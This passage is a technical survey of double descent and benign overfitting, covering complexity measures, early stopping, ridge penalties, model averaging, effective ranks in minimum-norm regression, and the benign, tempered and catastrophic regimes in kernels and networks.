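*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) provides some direct evidence about the features that toy networks learn. The networks receive inputs with 10,000 possible features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compress each input into as few as two hidden numbers and then reconstruct it. With two hidden numbers, each training example and each feature corresponds to an arrow in a plane, so they can be plotted.

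After training on a small dataset, the network had stored individual data points. The vectors for the training examples pointed in evenly spaced directions, while those for the features showed no clear order. After training on a large dataset, the vectors for a handful of features were evenly spaced and those for the data points were scattered. Test loss peaked at dataset sizes between these two, where neither set of vectors was cleanly arranged.

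This result explains what changes at the threshold in at least one trained network. Below a certain amount of data, the network can reduce its loss most easily by memorizing the examples. Above that amount, there are too many to memorize, and the network has to represent what they have in common. However, the network is tiny and reconstructs artificial inputs, and nobody has shown that the peak in a ResNet or a transformer arises in the same way.

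### The dispute over how to measure complexity

Double descent seems to contradict the classical U-shaped curve only if the horizontal axis measures complexity. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that the axis does not measure complexity in Belkin's experiments outside deep learning.

Curth and colleagues' simplest case is Belkin's experiment with decision trees. A tree splits the data into groups called leaves and predicts the average label in each. Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree. Once more leaves were no longer useful, they fixed the tree's size and averaged over a growing number of trees. Their horizontal axis counts the total leaves across all trees, so it first tracks the size of one tree and then the number of trees. Curth and colleagues varied each separately. Test error followed a U-shaped curve or fell steadily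 as they added leaves, and it fell steadily as they added trees, so neither change alone produced a double descent. They could move or remove the peak by changing when they switched from adding leaves to adding trees.

The switch is harder to see in linear regression, where only the number of features changes. Curth and colleagues prove that a minimum-norm fit with more features than examples is identical to an ordinary least-squares fit on n new features, built from the inputs without using the labels. Past the threshold, training still fits only n coefficients to the labels, and extra features only improve those n new features. By changing when the model switches from fitting more coefficients to improving a fixed number of features, Curth and colleagues moved the peak away from p = n and even produced several peaks.

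They then proposed a replacement for counting parameters. In all these methods, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. If the weights for input x are s₁(x), …, sₙ(x), the effective number of parameters is

n × the average of s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)² over a chosen set of inputs.

A method that averages the labels of the ten nearest examples gives each a weight of 0.1, and the squares of those weights add up to 0.1. Multiplying that sum by 1,000 training examples gives 100 effective parameters. A model that interpolates puts all the weight for each training input on that input's own label, so its effective parameter count on the training inputs equals n, the number of training examples, however large the model is. The count can be much lower on test inputs, and in Belkin's experiments it fell as models grew past the interpolation threshold. When Curth and colleagues plotted test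 error against this test-input count, the larger models moved back toward lower values and the curves were U-shaped again.

The effective number of parameters on test inputs correctly identifies which models are sensitive to noise, but it cannot independently explain why they predict badly, because it is proportional to the variance that produces the peak. For fixed weights and noise of variance σ², the variance of a prediction is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, so the effective number of parameters is n/σ² times the average variance. In the least-squares example, γ = 0.5 and γ = 2 both have a variance of 1 and therefore the same effective number of parameters, but their excess risks are 1 and 3.5.

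Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, make a similar objection and test the claim with a measure that does not use test error. They represent each input by its feature vector and calculate one minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the vectors of two different inputs. Complexity is close to 0 when the vectors are nearly parallel, because the model has to treat all inputs alike, and close to 1 when they are nearly perpendicular, because it can treat each input separately. For networks, whose features change during training, they use the gradients of the output with respect to the parameters and give more weight to the training steps that reduced the loss most.

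In May 2026 they reran Belkin's experiments with this measure. Random Fourier features and random forests still had a second descent, contrary to what Curth and colleagues had found. Neural networks and gradient boosting, which adds small trees one after another to correct earlier errors, did not. For those two methods, the larger models were less complex by this measure.

Allerbo and Schön also identified a flaw in Belkin's network experiment on MNIST. Below the threshold, each network started from the trained weights of the next smaller one, while above it every network started from random weights. The second descent began exactly where the starting procedure changed. However, Belkin and colleagues had also run a version with random starts throughout, and double descent was still visible. Allerbo and Schön also used random starts throughout on CIFAR-10, and test error again fell, peaked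 and fell as the number of hidden units increased.

Two other measures concern neural networks directly. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends Curth's effective parameters to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and finds that the number used on test data also falls past the threshold. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) counts the directions in parameter space that the data determine. Among networks with near-zero training loss, this count followed test error closely, even though it was computed from the training data alone. Wilson builds on that result, arguing that the volume of flat solutions grows with network size, so training finds them more easily. Curth and colleagues object that the count of directions does not fall past the threshold in linear regression, so it cannot explain double descent there.

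No measure of complexity has resolved the question, and two careful ones lead to opposite conclusions about random forests. Researchers disagree about how to define complexity, but nobody disputes that a network with 64 filters can predict better than one with 10 when both fit the same noisy data exactly. Engineers choose the number of parameters, so plotting test error against it remains useful even if the error follows a U against some deeper measure of complexity.

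### Early stopping, tuned penalties and averaging

The peak depends on training to an exact fit. Developers often use early stopping, which ends training when error on held-out examples is lowest. When Nakkiran and colleagues stopped each network at its best point, most of their peaks disappeared. Their hypothesis predicts this, because a network that never reaches zero training error never reaches the threshold. One exception was ResNets on CIFAR-100 without label noise, where test error still peaked. They saw no case in which more data increased test error with optimal stopping.

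Penalties on large coefficients have a similar effect. Ridge regression minimizes the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, and approaches the minimum-norm solution as λ goes to zero. In the example with equally informative features, the best value of λ is γσ²/r². With this penalty, the excess risks at γ = 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 2 and 10 are 0.74, 1.59, 1.98, 3.11 and 4.59, so the peak and most of the error near the threshold are gone. Hastie and colleagues proved that in this setting tuned ridge regression beats the exact fit at every γ, and that leave-one-out cross-validation finds a penalty that is just as good when the dataset is large. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved for similar linear models that more data never hurts once the penalty is tuned.

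In this model, stopping short of the global training optimum gives lower test error than reaching it. The difference is very large near the interpolation threshold and small far beyond it. At γ = 10, stopping short of an exact fit reduces excess risk by less than 1%. The advantage can vanish when the signal lies mainly along the directions in which the features vary most.

Averaging several models also removes much of the peak, because models that fit the same noise in different ways make errors that partly cancel. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five ResNets, each with a different random set of wrong labels, and combined their predictions by vote. This reduced test error most around the threshold. Wilson and Izmailov found in 2020 that averaging over many separately trained networks could eliminate the peak.

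Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, tried in November 2026 to isolate what such averaging repairs. They start from coding theory, in which a predictor that gives probability q to an outcome needs −log q units to encode it. A network's excess test loss is then the extra length it needs for new data. They prove that this is at most the sum of four terms:

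1. the difference between the network's performance on the real data and on data from the closest distribution that it can express;
2. the cost that even the best possible predictor must pay in the worst case for not knowing the true parameters;
3. the cost of assuming a particular prior, a weighting of parameter settings made before seeing the data;
4. the gap between a single trained network and a Bayesian average, which combines the predictions of all parameter settings according to how well they fit the data and the prior.

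The second term can only grow as the network grows, so it cannot produce a descent. To remove the first term, Cheng and Spiegel trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels. Every class then has a true probability of 10%, which any of their networks can express. They compared ordinary SGD with an approximate Bayesian average from eight noisy training runs.

Near the threshold, the networks trained with SGD had an average test loss of 8.66, against 2.30 for the Bayesian average. Assigning 10% probability to each class would give a loss of 2.30, while a loss of 8.66 corresponds to giving the correct label a typical probability of about 1 in 5,800. Because the labels are random, both kinds of predictor are wrong nine times in ten, but the single networks are highly confident in their wrong answers. Cheng and Spiegel consider the gap in the fourth term a major contributor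 to the peak.

The evidence supports that conclusion but does not prove it. The four terms add up to an upper limit on the loss, so a large term need not appear in the actual loss. The Bayesian average is only approximate, and it is not an average of exact fits, because the method samples parameter settings in proportion to their probability instead of minimizing the training loss. The more practical test was to average networks trained with ordinary SGD. With 20% label noise, test error normally rose between two widths near the threshold, but it fell when 32 or more networks were averaged. With entirely random labels, the loss still rose even after averaging 16 networks.

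Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent has little practical relevance because so many ordinary precautions weaken the peak. They note that it is generally absent from the large studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, and suggest that regularization may be the reason. They think researchers should use double descent to test general theories of learning rather than treat it as a puzzle to solve for its own sake.

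Language models may improve smoothly with size for a simpler reason. Developers have usually trained them on so much text, most of it seen only once or a few times, that the models come nowhere near fitting all of it exactly. They are well below the interpolation threshold, where both classical theory and Nakkiran's hypothesis allow larger models to do better, so their smooth improvement is weak evidence about the effects of exact fitting. Repeating part of the text many times during training can bring back a peak in test error.

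## Minimum-norm linear regression, where harmless noise fitting is proved

In the simplest linear model that Hastie and colleagues analyzed, every feature has the same variance. A fit with enough features to absorb the noise with little harm to its predictions also misses most of the true pattern. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019), Bartlett, Long and colleagues let the variances differ. They proved that a minimum-norm fit can then absorb all the noise in its training labels and still predict almost as well as the best linear predictor, and they identified which patterns of variance allow this.

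### Why gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm solution

Let the rows of a matrix X be the n training inputs, and let y be the list of their labels. A linear predictor with coefficients θ outputs ⟨x, θ⟩ and fits the data exactly when Xθ = y. Gradient descent on the average squared error repeats the step

θ ← θ − (2η/n) · Xᵀ(Xθ − y),

where η is the step size. Each step adds some multiple of every training input to θ. If θ starts at zero, it therefore remains a weighted sum of training inputs, and the exact fit it reaches has the form θ̂ = Xᵀa for some list of weights a.

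Any other exact fit can be written θ̂ + v. It gives the same outputs on the training data, so Xv = 0. Then ⟨θ̂, v⟩ = ⟨a, Xv⟩ = 0, which means that v is perpendicular to θ̂, and by Pythagoras

‖θ̂ + v‖² = ‖θ̂‖² + ‖v‖².

Every other exact fit therefore has a larger norm than θ̂. Suppose the only training input is (2, 1), with label 5. Gradient descent from zero moves along the direction (2, 1) and stops at θ = (2, 1), whose squared norm is 5. The coefficients (0, 5) fit equally well, but their squared norm is 25. Gradient descent that started at (0, 5) would stay there, because the loss is already zero. In general, gradient descent ends at the exact fit closest to its starting point, as Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin point out.

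### Effective ranks and the cost of noise

The theorem describes the inputs by their variance in different directions. Any input distribution with mean zero has perpendicular directions along which the components of the input x are uncorrelated. Their variances, in decreasing order, are the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the covariance matrix. Bartlett, Long and colleagues assume that these components, once rescaled, are independent and sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are about as rare as under a bell curve. The labels are y = ⟨x, θ*⟩ plus noise of variance σ².

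Two "effective ranks" describe the directions that remain after the strongest k:

- r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}
- R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

If the m remaining directions have the same variance, both ranks equal m. If one direction has nearly all the remaining variance, both ranks are close to 1.

The cutoff k* is the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant above 1 that the theorem does not specify. It separates a few strong directions from a large number of weak ones. If k* is less than a certain constant fraction of n, the noise adds an amount to the expected excess risk that is within a constant factor of

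σ² · (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

If k* is larger than that, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ².

The term k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients from n noisy examples, and n/R_{k*} is the error from absorbing noise in the weak directions. To correct an error at one training input, the fit adds a multiple of that input's weak part to θ. This changes the prediction at that input in proportion to the overlap of the weak part with itself, which is about S, the sum of the weak variances. It changes the prediction at a new input in proportion to the overlap of two unrelated weak parts, which averages zero and has variance Q, the sum of the squared weak variances. A correction of size σ therefore changes a new prediction by about σ√Q/S. The n corrections partly cancel, and their combined squared effect is about nσ²Q/S², which is σ²n/R_{k*}.

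This calculation works only if the corrections barely interfere with one another. The condition r_k ≥ bn ensures that no combination of the n weak parts nearly cancels, so the fit does not need the huge coefficients that cause the peak at the interpolation threshold.

The fit must also preserve the signal. The 2019 theorem bounds the loss of signal by a constant times ‖θ*‖²λ₁ · max(√(r₀/n), r₀/n), plus a term that shrinks as n grows. With λ₁ fixed at 1, overfitting is benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all go to zero. The total variance has to be small compared with n, but it must be spread across more than n weak directions of similar size. If all variances are equal, as in Hastie's model, n/R_{k*} can be small, but r₀ is then the number of features, so r₀/n cannot be small.

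### A worked example

With n = 100 examples, five directions of variance 1 and 10,000 directions of variance 0.001, r₀ = 15 and r₄ = 11, but r₅ = 10,000, so k* = 5 for any b up to 100. The table compares this case with one that has the same total variance in its weak directions but only 200 of them.

| | 10,000 weak directions of variance 0.001 | 200 weak directions of variance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
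| Total weak variance | 10 | 10 |
| r₅ and R₅ | 10,000 | 200 |
| k*/n | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| n/R₅ | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Noise cost, up to constants | 0.06σ² | 0.55σ² |
| Noise cost, sharper approximation | 0.05σ² | 1.0σ² |
| Shrinkage of the strong coefficients | 9% | 5% |

The sharper figures come from a standard approximation used in *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (Laitinen Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli, 2026). Let κ be the number for which the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) over all directions equals n, and let D be the sum of the squares of the same fractions. Noise then adds about σ²D/(n − D) to the test error. With 10,000 weak directions, κ is about 0.104, D is about 5.0 and the added error is about 0.053σ². Noise would add about the same amount to an ordinary regression restricted in advance to the five strong directions, so fitting all the noise exactly does almost no extra harm here.

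With 200 weak directions, the noise can spread over only twice as many directions as there are examples, and fitting it adds an error about as large as the noise itself. Here r₅ is 2n, so k* equals 5 only if b is at most 2. For larger b, the theorem guarantees only that the added error is at least a constant times σ².

The strong coefficients shrink because the weak directions compete to explain the labels. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin show that, when the weak parts overlap little, the strong coefficients are close to the ridge regression solution that minimizes

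‖X_strong θ − y‖² + S‖θ‖²,

where S = 10 is the total weak variance. Nobody has set a penalty, but the data behave as if someone had. With 100 examples of variance 1, each strong coefficient comes out at about 100/(100 + 10), or 91% of its true value. The resulting loss of accuracy is just under 1% of the signal's variance.

The original signal bound is much looser, since √(r₀/n) is 0.39 here. A sharper bound by Tsigler and Bartlett uses the square of S/n, which is 0.01, but it adds all the signal in the weak directions. The fit can hardly recover that part, so benign overfitting also requires the true pattern to depend mainly on the strong directions. Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026) call this condition alignment in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum $\ell_q$-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*.

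Many other exact fits in this example predict very badly. Suppose the noise variance and the true strong coefficients are all 1. A fit can set one strong coefficient to 101 and use the 10,000 weak features to cancel the resulting errors at all 100 training inputs. Its training loss is still zero, but its excess risk is above 10,000. Its squared norm is about 100,000, compared with about 14 for the minimum-norm solution.

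But training doesn't have to reach the minimum norm exactly. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) showed in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* that, for Gaussian inputs, with high probability all exact fits with norm up to B have an expected squared error of at most about B²S/n, where S can again leave out a small number of strong directions. When the conditions for benign overfitting hold, an exact fit with twice the minimum squared norm therefore has a total error of at most about 2σ², where the best possible error is σ². This bound avoids the failure that Nagarajan and Kolter proved for other bounds because it covers only predictors with zero training error. It also replaces r₀ with a quantity that ignores the largest variances, so a few very strong directions do no harm.

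### A simple part and a spiky part

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin describe benign exact fits as the sum of two functions, f = f₀ + Δ. The simple part f₀ is useful for prediction, and the spiky part Δ fits the residuals at the training points. In the worked example, f₀ uses the five strong features and Δ uses the 10,000 weak ones. *A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property* (2022) divides the fit in the same way and describes the overfitting component as "not expected to be a good estimator of anything."

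Suppose the true value at a training input is 2, but noise made its label 5. The simple part outputs about 2. The whole function must output exactly 5, so the spiky part outputs about 3. The weak part of this input overlaps with itself by about 10, so the fit can produce the extra 3 by adding 0.3 times that weak part to the coefficients.

A new input with the same five strong features has its own random weak features. The simple part again outputs about 2. The new weak features typically overlap with the old ones by 0.1 in either direction, so the correction of 3 changes the new prediction by about 0.03. If the noise has variance 1, the corrections for all 100 training examples together change the prediction by about 0.1. Errors in the five estimated coefficients change it more, typically by about 0.2.

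If the same training input came up again, the fit would output 5 and be wrong by 3. This hardly affects the average error, because a random new input almost never has the same 10,000 weak features. But an attacker who chooses the weak features can make the spiky part large.

A method can also have a spiky part built in. Kernel smoothing predicts a weighted average of nearby labels, giving closer examples more weight, and a bandwidth h sets how far the averaging extends. One version uses the weight (distance/h)⁻ᵃ for examples within distance h and zero beyond. This weight becomes infinite at a training input, so the prediction there equals that input's own label, and the fit is exact for every bandwidth. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin review a theorem showing that, for inputs with d coordinates, this method's error falls at the best possible rate for smooth target functions if a is between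 0 and d/2 and h is well chosen. With a poor choice of h, the method can average too much or too little even though its training error is still zero.

### How narrow the conditions are

For a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions, benign overfitting requires the variances to decrease at almost exactly one rate. Bartlett, Long and colleagues considered

λ_k = 1 / (k^α · (ln(k + 1))^β)

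and proved that it is benign only if α = 1 and β is greater than 1. If the variances fall as 1/k², for example, r_k is roughly k, so k* is roughly bn. The number of strong directions then grows in proportion to the data, and the noise cost never goes to zero. If they fall as 1/k, the total variance is infinite.

Even when overfitting is benign, the error from fitting noise can shrink very slowly as examples are added. With α = 1 and β = 2, r_k is roughly k·ln k, and both parts of this error fall in proportion to 1/ln n. Halving the error therefore requires squaring the number of examples, for instance from 10,000 to 100 million.

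Benign overfitting is much easier to get when the number of features is finite but grows faster than the number of examples, n. In the paper's main example, the variances fall exponentially across directions, and the same small extra variance is added to each. Overfitting is benign if there are far more directions than examples and the extra variance adds up to much less than n. The extra variance must not be exponentially small, because then too many directions would have original variances well above it. Bartlett, Long and colleagues regard this as the typical case of benign overfitting and the infinite-dimensional case as unusual.

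Small changes to the variances can greatly change the error from fitting noise. Laitinen Imanov and colleagues constructed two sequences of covariance matrices whose difference becomes negligible by two standard measures of matrix size. The error from fitting noise goes to zero for one sequence and to about 0.17σ² for the other. Slight changes to many small variances can together alter how many directions are available to absorb noise. The directions that matter most have variances close to κ. By contrast, adding k very strong directions changes D/n, which determines this error, by at most 3k/n, however large their variances are.

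It is therefore hard to confirm from an estimated covariance matrix that overfitting will be benign. The covariance matrix of a network's learned features also changes during training. In the same authors' experiments with one step of feature learning, the matrix changed by a factor of more than 100 in one standard measure, but D/n changed by less than 0.04.

Shrinkage can cause substantial test error even when the labels contain no noise. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies a simplified problem with one informative direction of variance γ and d uninformative directions of variance 1. The label is the informative coordinate, rescaled to variance 1. The minimum-norm fit multiplies the correct prediction by nγ/(nγ + d), so it is accurate only when n is much larger than d/γ. For γ = 100, d = 50,000 and n = 500, this factor is one half and the test error is 0.2525, compared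 with 1 for always predicting zero.

A different weighted sum of training inputs reaches the same error with about 15 examples, but it has to overshoot the training labels, outputting about 26 at every training input when every label is 1. A single pass of stochastic gradient descent with a large learning rate can find predictors of this kind. Training to the global optimum is a mistake in this setting because the exact fit's predictions on new inputs are too close to zero, not because they are extreme. Its error never exceeds that of predicting zero everywhere.

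### Other norms and other distributions

The original theorem covers one norm and sub-Gaussian inputs. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (Shang, 2021) gives a sufficient condition for benign overfitting when inputs have heavier tails. The condition requires that the inputs not be too concentrated near zero, rather than that extreme values be rare.

The choice of norm matters because gradient descent has an implicit bias toward the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, and other optimizers have other biases. In various settings, Adam selects the minimum-ℓ∞ solution, which is the exact fit whose largest coefficient, in absolute value, is as small as possible. The ℓ_q norm is (|θ₁|^q + |θ₂|^q + …)^(1/q), so q = 2 gives the usual norm and q = 1 gives the sum of absolute values.

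In September 2026, Barzilai and Shamir proved in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* that overfitting can be benign for every ℓq norm with q above 1, including ℓ∞. They assume independent sub-Gaussian features. In their simplest version, the target depends only on a strong group of features whose size is small compared with n, and the m weak features all have the same variance s². For the usual ℓ2 norm, it is enough that ms² is much smaller than n and n is much smaller than m. For ℓ∞, m²s² has to be much smaller than n.

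The worked example meets the first requirement, with ms² = 10, n = 100 and m = 10,000. It fails the second by a wide margin, since m²s² is 100,000. If the noise variance and the true strong coefficients are 1, the 10,000 weak features can fit all 100 labels with no coefficient above about 0.1. The minimum-ℓ∞ fit must stay within the same limit, so it shrinks the strong coefficients from 1 to about 0.1 or less. An optimizer that finds this fit loses nearly all the signal, even though overfitting the same data can be harmless with a different optimizer.

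For q = 1, Barzilai and Shamir found a case of catastrophic overfitting. If every feature takes one of two opposite values at random and the noise has a suitable distribution, then with a probability of at least one in five, the excess risk is at least σ²·ln(n)/9, which grows without limit as data are added. With Gaussian features of the same variances, the excess risk goes to zero. The minimum-ℓ₁ fit to the two-valued features minimizes the largest error on the training data, so a few extreme labels can control it. With Gaussian features, it approximately minimizes the average squared error. The proof needs more than 2n·2ⁿ features, which is far more than any real dataset has for even moderate n. However, in a small experiment with 75 examples and 2,000 cosine features, the minimum-ℓ₁ fit did clearly worse than the fits that minimized the other two norms.

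Adamczak and colleagues followed in October 2026 with bounds for all finite q above 1 that cover several wider classes of distribution, including some with only mild limits on extreme values. They also discuss an earlier result by Donhauser and colleagues for a target that depends on a single feature. With n² Gaussian features, the excess risk from minimizing the ℓ₁ norm falls only as σ²/ln n, while a q slightly above 1 achieves nearly σ²/n, even though the ℓ₁ norm favors solutions with few nonzero coefficients, which suit this target. A strong preference for such solutions helps find the signal, but it also forces the noise into a few coefficients, where it adds more error.

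### Two-layer networks and attention models

The 2019 theorem does not apply directly even to networks that stay close to linear during training, because their features are not independent in the way it assumes. Most proofs for networks instead assume simpler data, in which each input is yμ plus random noise. Here y = ±1 is the class, and μ is a fixed signal vector whose length measures the strength of the signal.

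Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, analyzed two-layer networks trained by gradient descent on such data with a small fraction of the labels flipped. The networks fit every training label, including the flipped ones, and their test error approaches the noise rate. If the noise has variance 1 in each of d coordinates, the proof requires d to be larger than constant multiples of n‖μ‖² and of n²·ln n. The test error is close to the noise rate only if n‖μ‖⁴/d is also large.

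A rough calculation explains these conditions. Suppose a linear classifier adds up all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, with n = 100, d = 100,000, ‖μ‖ = 10 and one wrong label. At a new input, the signal contributes about n‖μ‖² = 10,000 in the correct direction and the noise contributes about √(nd), or roughly 3,000, in a random direction, so the prediction is nearly always right. At the mislabeled training input, the input's own noise contributes about d = 100,000 in the direction of the wrong label, which outweighs the signal. The classifier therefore reproduces the wrong label but still predicts new inputs accurately, like the linear fit with its spiky part.

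In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a sharp boundary between harmless and harmful overfitting. Each of the n training inputs has two patches, one with the signal μ and one with noise of variance σ_p² in each of d coordinates, and some labels are flipped. If n‖μ‖⁴ is larger than a constant times σ_p⁴d, the test error is close to the rate of flipped labels. If it is smaller than another constant times σ_p⁴d, the test error is at least ten percentage points above that rate. The training loss is close to zero in both cases. The proof, like Frei's, requires d to be larger than about n².

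An earlier paper, *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), found a similar boundary without label noise, using a smoother activation, max(z, 0)^q with q above 2. The test loss is small if n·SNR^q is large enough and stays above a constant if n·SNR^q is too small, where SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ_p√d) is the signal-to-noise ratio.

Related proofs cover other models under comparable assumptions. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) allows label noise and an adjustable offset but requires a strong enough signal and a large total variance. For regression, *Towards an Understanding of Benign Overfitting in Neural Networks* (2021) shows that a two-layer interpolating network can reach a nearly optimal error rate of √(ln n / n), under conditions on the dimension and on how quickly the noise in the inputs decays.

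Attention models, which include transformers, combine parts of an input called tokens according to learned weights. *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) derives separate error bounds for benign and harmful overfitting when each input has one signal token and one noise token and some labels are flipped. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) gives a condition for benign overfitting in models trained on deliberately altered inputs. The number of examples times the squared signal-to-noise ratio must not be too small, and the alterations must be small compared with the signal.

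This pattern appears in experiments with transformers that learn a classification task from labeled examples in their input. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) reports that the models could memorize noisy labels and still predict well if the signal was strong enough. When the test labels were also noisy, raising the dimension without strengthening the signal could make performance collapse.

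The dimension requirement is the main obstacle to applying these proofs to ordinary datasets. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all work on benign overfitting in networks requires the dimension to be well above the number of examples, n. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so its dimension is about one-sixteenth of n and about a millionth of the n² that Frei's and Kou's theorems require.

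## Low-dimensional data, where fitting noise costs accuracy

When the number of input coordinates is fixed, fitting noise usually keeps reducing accuracy even as the dataset grows. The simplest example is the nearest-neighbor rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training input. It fits the training data exactly because every training input is its own nearest neighbor.

Suppose there are two classes and a random share p of all labels is wrong. With enough data, the nearest training input is so close to the new one that both have the same true class. The copied label then disagrees with the new input's label when exactly one of the two is wrong, which has probability 2p(1 − p). For the mangoes, with p = 0.1, that is 18%, compared with a Bayes error of 10%. More data will neither remove the extra eight percentage points nor add to them. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that the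 limiting error of this rule is at most twice the Bayes error. Overfitting is called tempered when, as here, the excess risk settles at a finite positive value.

Memorizing wrong labels does not by itself cause the extra error. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares five classifiers on 4,096 examples with two classes. The label depends on one feature with eight possible values, and 16 binary features are irrelevant. The Bayes error is 15%. All five classifiers fit about 99.9% of the training labels.

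| Classifier | Excess risk (percentage points) | Variation in predictions (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorize-and-smooth | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| Random forest | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4 | 0.406 |
| Nearest neighbor | 12.5 | 0.642 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 13.1 | 0.660 |

The first of these, which Nikolaou built for the comparison, returns the stored label if the exact input was in the training data. Otherwise it takes a majority vote among training examples with the same value of the informative feature. Nikolaou proves that every interpolating classifier must store the same amount of label noise, here about 2,400 bits in total. The classifiers differ in how much that noise affects their predictions on new inputs. The last column measures this by how unpredictable a prediction is across newly drawn training samples.

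### Three regimes of overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) defines three regimes by the limit of a procedure's expected risk as the number of examples n grows and the data distribution stays fixed. The model may grow with n. Most proofs of benign overfitting instead let the data's dimension grow with n, so the two sets of results do not conflict.

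| Regime | Limit of risk in regression | Limit of error with K balanced classes | Kernel eigenvalues that produce it in regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Bayes error | Bayes error | λᵢ = 1/(i·(ln i)^α), with α > 1 |
| Tempered | Finite, above the Bayes error | Between the Bayes error and 1 − 1/K | λᵢ = 1/i^α, with α > 1 |
| Catastrophic | Infinite | 1 − 1/K, the error of random guessing | λᵢ = i^(−ln i), or a faster decrease |

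The last column covers kernel regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs. A function called the kernel measures similarity. An exact fit by kernel regression is a minimum-norm linear fit on infinitely many features, whose variances are the eigenvalues. The benign case is the same narrow one that Bartlett, Long and colleagues found for linear regression.

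In the approximation from the previous section, noise adds σ²D/(n − D) to the test error. In the tempered case, where the eigenvalues fall as 1/i^α, D/n tends to (α − 1)/α, so the excess risk tends to (α − 1)σ². As α increases, fewer weak directions remain to absorb noise, and the excess risk rises smoothly from almost nothing toward infinity. The derivation is not fully rigorous, because it treats the kernel's features as independent Gaussian variables. Simulations that used such features matched it closely.

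The Laplace kernel, exp(−distance/w), has α = (d + 1)/d on d-dimensional data, which gives an excess risk of σ²/d. Eigenvalues fall at the same rate for the kernel that describes very wide ReLU networks whose parameters barely change during training.

We can check the formula directly in one dimension, where the Laplace fit approaches straight lines between neighboring points as data accumulate. At a fraction t of the way between two points, the noise in the prediction has variance σ²·((1 − t)² + t²), which averages 2σ²/3 over the interval. The formula gives σ², which is the right order of magnitude but 1.5 times too large.

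The Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance²/w²), has eigenvalues that fall faster than any power of i, so its overfitting is catastrophic. But Mallinar and colleagues saw no sign of catastrophic overfitting on MNIST's 60,000 digits or on up to a million points from a 1,000-dimensional sphere. The three regimes describe what happens as the number of examples goes to infinity, and a real dataset can be far too small to show which one applies.

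### Experiments on networks

Mallinar and colleagues tested networks by plotting error on correctly labeled test data against the share of wrong training labels, a curve they call a noise profile. If overfitting were benign, this curve would drop toward zero as the training set grew. They trained a Wide ResNet to interpolate CIFAR-10 photographs sorted into animals and vehicles, and its profiles settled on a curve well above zero. Across their classification experiments, the profiles seemed to approach straight lines with slope one, so each extra percentage point of wrong training labels added about a point of test error. The nearest-neighbor rule has the same profile, because its error on correctly labeled test data equals the share of wrong training labels.

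The pattern also appeared on a task as simple as learning a constant function. Inputs came from a sphere in ten dimensions, every true label was 1, and some training labels were flipped. A perceptron trained to interpolate these data did not learn the function, even with hundreds of thousands of examples.

Stopping training early substantially reduced test error. On photographs of the house numbers 0 and 1, networks stopped at their best point approached zero error as the dataset grew, even with many wrong labels, while overfitting in the interpolating networks stayed tempered. In a regression task, test error was close to the Bayes error early in training and began to rise once training error fell below the noise level, where reducing it further requires fitting noise. These experiments mostly used no regularization, and the datasets were of moderate size.

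Later work only partly agrees. *Deep lifts* (2026) derives a lower bound on the risk of interpolating networks that is proportional to the share of corrupted labels, which is consistent with tempered overfitting.

The results in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) are harder to reconcile with Mallinar's. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which 1,400 were automobiles with random labels. Small and shallow networks got worse at this task as they memorized the automobiles, but the larger, deeper convolutional networks did not. The larger networks' test error was lowest after they had fit every random label, and stopping early gave no visible benefit.

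The outcome was similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs themselves, which suggests that the test on cats and dogs was not simply missing errors near automobiles.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová distinguish their question from benign overfitting. They asked whether the exact fit is the best point along one training run, whereas a benign fit must approach the Bayes error as data grow. The exact fit could be the best point in a run and still be tempered. The results of the two sets of experiments do conflict on whether early stopping helps deep networks, perhaps because the data differ. Telling zeros from ones is so easy that memorized labels cause most of the remaining error, while a network trained on only 5,600 correctly labeled cats and dogs may still be learning useful features late in training.

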